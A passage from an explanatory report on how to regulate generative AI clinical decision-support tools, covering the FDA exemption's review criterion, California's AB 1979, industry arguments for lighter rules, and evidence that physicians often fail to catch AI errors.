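The main argument for lighter rules is access to useful tools. The U.S. Chamber of Commerce warns in *Chamber Comments on FDA's Generative AI Medical Device Framework* (2026) that rules that are too strict or too loose could delay them and discourage investment. The Chamber represents companies that would save money under lighter rules, but the argument about access does not depend on its motives. In the benchmark by Wu and colleagues, doing nothing had more potential for severe harm than any model's advice.

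A second argument is that developers replace their models within months, so a long review could leave patients with an older and less accurate version. The FDA is asking whether it could accept more uncertainty before a product goes on sale if the maker monitored it closely afterwards. This approach would work better for errors that people notice and report than for omissions or a false dose that looks like an ordinary prescription.

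Supporters of stricter rules argue that human review is not enough protection. The legislator who introduced California's AB 1979 cites a 2023 study in which a systematically biased model reduced clinicians' diagnostic accuracy from 73% to 62%, according to the California Board of Behavioral Sciences' *Bill Analysis* (2026). The case for stricter rules is even stronger for products that patients use alone. A professional may be better able to recognize a questionable answer, while a patient may rely on it more heavily, according to the National Law Review's *Generative AI Is Coming to Medical Devices*.

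### When reviewers do not review

The federal exemption requires that a professional be able to review the basis of a recommendation, but a professional who can review it may not do so. Even those who read the sources may be misled. Physicians who checked CORA's citations often gave up correct answers when a passage seemed to support a wrong one. If Peng and Feng are right that citations can discourage further checking, citations that help software meet the fourth criterion could also make careful review less likely.

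Congress allowed the Secretary of Health and Human Services to remove a type of software from the exemption after finding that it would be reasonably likely to have serious adverse health consequences. The Secretary must give notice, allow time for comment and have evidence of the danger. That evidence may be hard to get, because makers of exempt software, unlike device makers, do not have to report injuries to the FDA.

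California's AB 1979 would require hospitals and clinics, as employers, to take reasonable steps to ensure that professionals can still use independent judgment when AI informs their care. It would also ban them from letting AI independently perform clinical functions that legally require a license. Opponents, including the health records company Epic, say the bill is too rigid for tools already in wide use. A Senate committee amended the bill in July to remove a stricter requirement that no clinical decision rest solely on the software's output. In its August analysis, the California Board of Behavioral Sciences listed the bill as pending before a Senate committee.

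What remains of the rule protects a physician's ability to disagree with the software, which matters if an employer expects staff to follow it. It would do less for a physician who is free to disagree but has two minutes to read the note, unless "reasonable steps" came to include giving physicians enough time.

The FDA's answer is mostly about design. It advises makers to put the information most relevant to the decision first and avoid overloading the reader, and says that some may need to test whether their product meets the fourth criterion in use. It does not specify what such a test should measure. A maker could test whether physicians can find and understand the basis of a recommendation, or could insert known errors and count how many they catch, as researchers did in Pakistan. The second test would be much more informative, because it would show whether physicians notice an error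 such as a tripled opioid dose.
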